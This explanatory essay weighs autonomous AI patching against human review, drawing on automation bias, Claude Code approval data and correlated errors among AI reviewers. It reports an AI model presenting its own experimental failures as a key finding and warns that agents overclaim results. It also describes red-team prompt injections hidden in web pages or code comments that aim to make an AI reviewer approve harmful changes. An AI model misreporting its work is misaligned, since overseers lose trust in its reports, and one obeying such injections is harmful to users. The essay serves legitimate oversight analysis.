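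The security newsletter Resilient Cyber had already argued that human approval was no longer a real safety check. In *The human in the loop illusion*, it calls the debate over auto mode one of the year's most important in AI agent security, because Anthropic had admitted that many approvals were not meaningful reviews.

Other practitioners trust these systems less. Tyler Reguly of Fortra would not yet let AI repair critical systems, and Daniel Stenberg wants people to approve every change to curl. Patching quickly also carries risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, a weekly commentary on AI, notes a rise in computer incidents in mid-November that the affected organizations did not blame on attackers. Some of them said that rushed patching had crashed their systems.

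The two camps are partly talking about different kinds of action. A bad command on a developer's own machine usually harms only the person using it, while a bad change to curl could reach billions of devices. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a company's customers depend on. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes Kai, an engineer who uses auto mode for all the code he writes and often runs three or four sessions at once. When Claude reviews other teams' code on his behalf, he turns auto mode off and reads each review himself.

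### Weighing delay against error

The reasoning behind isolating a suspicious computer at once also applies to patches. A machine should act without review when its mistakes cost less, on average, than the delay:

chance of a wrong action × harm it does < expected loss from waiting

Suppose a patch has a 2% chance of being wrong, and a wrong patch does 100 units of damage. Installing it immediately has an expected loss of 0.02 × 100 = 2 units. A reviewer can look at it ten days from now, and a successful attack before then would do 1,000 units of damage.

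| Chance of an attack | Expected loss from waiting ten days | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a day | 10 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 10 | Act at once |
| 1.4% spread over a year | 10 × (0.014 ÷ 365) × 1,000 ≈ 0.4 | Review first |

The lower row uses VulnCheck's figure for the share of flaws that are exploited, so it roughly represents an average flaw. A 0.1% daily chance of exploitation adds up to about 31% over a year, a level that only a small minority of flaws would reach.

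The same numbers show how long a defender can afford to wait. Waiting costs 1 a day for the dangerous flaw and about 0.04 a day for the average one. If the patch is as unreliable as those of the best agents in Team Atlanta's test, the expected loss from installing it rises from 2 to 20:

| Chance that the patch is wrong | Longest worthwhile wait, dangerous flaw | Longest worthwhile wait, average flaw |
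|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 days | 52 days |
| 20% | 20 days | 521 days |

With patches of that quality, even the dangerous flaw can wait almost three weeks for a reviewer. Better patches therefore strengthen the case for autonomy more than additional findings do. A busy review team also strengthens it, because every hour the team spends on one patch delays the rest of the queue.

The chance of an attack can also rise while a patch waits. Once a fix is public, a flaw that could have waited 52 days may soon be able to wait only two. It would make sense to review a patch in private and let machines install it quickly after publication, which is roughly how Chrome updates work.

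Instead of installing a permanent patch or doing nothing, a defender can often block suspicious traffic. Suppose that blocking also has a 2% chance of being a mistake, but the loss from a mistake is only 5 because an operator can undo the block in minutes. The expected loss is 0.1, so blocking at once is worthwhile even for the average flaw. If the block stops the attack, the reviewer can then take longer over the patch.

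Averages don't show how the harm is distributed. If a vendor sends a bad patch to a million customers, it may fail for all of them on the same day, as CrowdStrike's file did in 2024. The cost in the formula has to include the harm to all of them, unless the vendor releases the patch in stages.

The people who decide may also bear only part of the harm their decisions cause. A maintainer who merges a bad patch can expect public blame, while users who are attacked during a long review rarely learn who was responsible for the delay. This pushes maintainers and regulators to be too cautious. Companies that sell automatic responses have the opposite incentive.

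For new medicines, the rule nearly always favors waiting, because most drugs fail in trials and some harms are permanent. Baricitinib was an exception during the Covid emergency, when each week of delay led to many deaths and the drug already had a safety record.

### Approval without checking

So far the calculation has assumed that a reviewer catches every wrong patch. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explains why people who supervise machines may catch few of the mistakes. She discusses industrial plants in which a computer controls the process and an operator steps in if something goes wrong. People cannot watch closely for long when almost nothing happens. Operators who rarely control the process also lose the skill to do so, and a more reliable machine gives them even less practice. The plant's owner then asks the operator to judge whether the computer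 has decided well, even though the owner installed it because it decides better or faster than the operator.

*AI and the ironies of automation* applies these points to office workers who now monitor AI agents instead of doing the work themselves.

Experiments have since confirmed that people rely too much on automated advice, a tendency called automation bias. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right but missed six events. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of those events, compared with 97% for students without it. In a 2023 experiment led by the radiologist Thomas Dratsch, doctors rated mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced doctors fell from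 about 80% to 20%. Expertise offered only partial protection, since the accuracy of the most experienced doctors still fell from 82% to about 45%.

Approval requests from AI agents seem to produce the same habit. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved 97% of requests to run a command. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users were careless. Stronger evidence is that about 62% of users had at some point turned the requests off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

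In a direct test that Anthropic also ran, an outside firm recruited 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was an ordinary coding study, and at one point replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after more than 50 requests. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), regardless of session length.

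Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when customers let it run longer. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so people probably do better on their own projects. Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is less reliable, because a model graded the harm and users who choose auto mode may do different work.

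A low catch rate can reverse the decision to review first. A review prevents only the mistakes that the reviewer catches, so for a patch with an expected loss of 2 it saves:

catch rate × 2

At a catch rate of 13.6%, that is about 0.3, less than the 0.4 in harm from an average flaw over ten days of waiting. The reviewer would have to catch at least 19% of wrong patches to justify the delay. Nobody knows whether a catch rate for dangerous commands carries over to patches, but an organization that relies on human approval should know how often its reviewers catch wrong patches. Airports measure their screeners' catch rate by inserting fake images of weapons into baggage scans. A software team could similarly put a few deliberately wrong patches into its private review queue, as long as it removes them before release.

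People pay much more attention to some requests than to others. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed before starting work. A plan is one large decision about something the user cares about, while permission requests can interrupt a developer hundreds of times a day. The maintainers in METR's study would also have turned down about half of the AI patches that passed their tests. They knew their projects well, and bad patches were common enough to keep them alert. If AI tools improve until only one patch in fifty is wrong, reviewers may start to approve patches with as little attention as developers give to permission requests.

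### When an AI reviewer makes the same mistakes

An AI reviewer does not get tired, but it may miss the same errors as the AI that found the flaw or wrote the patch. Suppose 20 of every 100 patches are wrong. If the reviewer catches 90% of those and passes all the good ones, it approves 82 patches, two of which are wrong. If it catches only half because it often makes the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the patches, it approves 90, ten of which are wrong. The chance that an approved patch is wrong rises from about 2% to 11%. In the example with the dangerous flaw, the expected loss from acting would then be 11, slightly more than the loss from waiting ten days.

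Recent tests by the research group Epoch AI give some reason to worry about relying on models to review their own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met the group's standard for employees on tasks drawn from the group's work, and that the models preferred their own output to better human work. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a text-length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A second copy of the model that read only the write-up could easily have accepted that conclusion.

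Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Owen and Bye warn in the subtitle that AI will claim more than it has achieved. It is unclear how far these results from research tasks apply to security, where a test can often show whether a flaw is real.

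Clear tests seem to reduce the problem. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) had four models write texts under rules that a simple program can check. When a draft broke a rule, each model could accept or reject an edit that the program had confirmed would fix it. The models showed little or no tendency to defend their own writing. An AI reviewer should therefore be most dependable on questions such as whether a program still crashes. It should be less dependable at catching the most common mistake in Team Atlanta's test, patches that changed the program's intended behavior.

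Using different models helps somewhat, but Contrast Security's panel of three models still passed as many false findings as real ones. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public code, so they may share some misconceptions. A reviewer that sees the code and its specification but not the author's explanation is less likely to repeat the author's reasoning.

Adding a human reviewer doesn't guarantee independent errors either. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the human testers refused only six (5%) of them, compared with about 15% of the commands the check blocked. The commands the check missed were apparently also harder for people to recognize. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

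Attackers can also target an AI reviewer. They might hide instructions in a web page or code comment to persuade it that a harmful change is safe. Trajectory Labs tried 72 such attacks ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But with only 72 scenarios, the true success rate for new ones could be as high as about 4%. The attacks had also been tuned to an older Claude model, whereas a serious attacker would tune theirs to the current one. Another company, Apollo Research, had earlier found gaps that Anthropic was able to use to reduce auto mode's miss rate on Apollo's attacks from 12% to 7%.

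Specialists could estimate what share of machine-approved patches are wrong by auditing a random sample. If they check 150 patches and find no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 2%. If a fifth of the patches are wrong, a sample of 20 has a 99% chance of including at least one bad patch. The human work depends on how precise an estimate the organization wants, and hardly at all on how many patches the machines produce. The specialists still have to know the program well enough to reject a patch like the one for mruby, which stopped the crash without fixing its cause.
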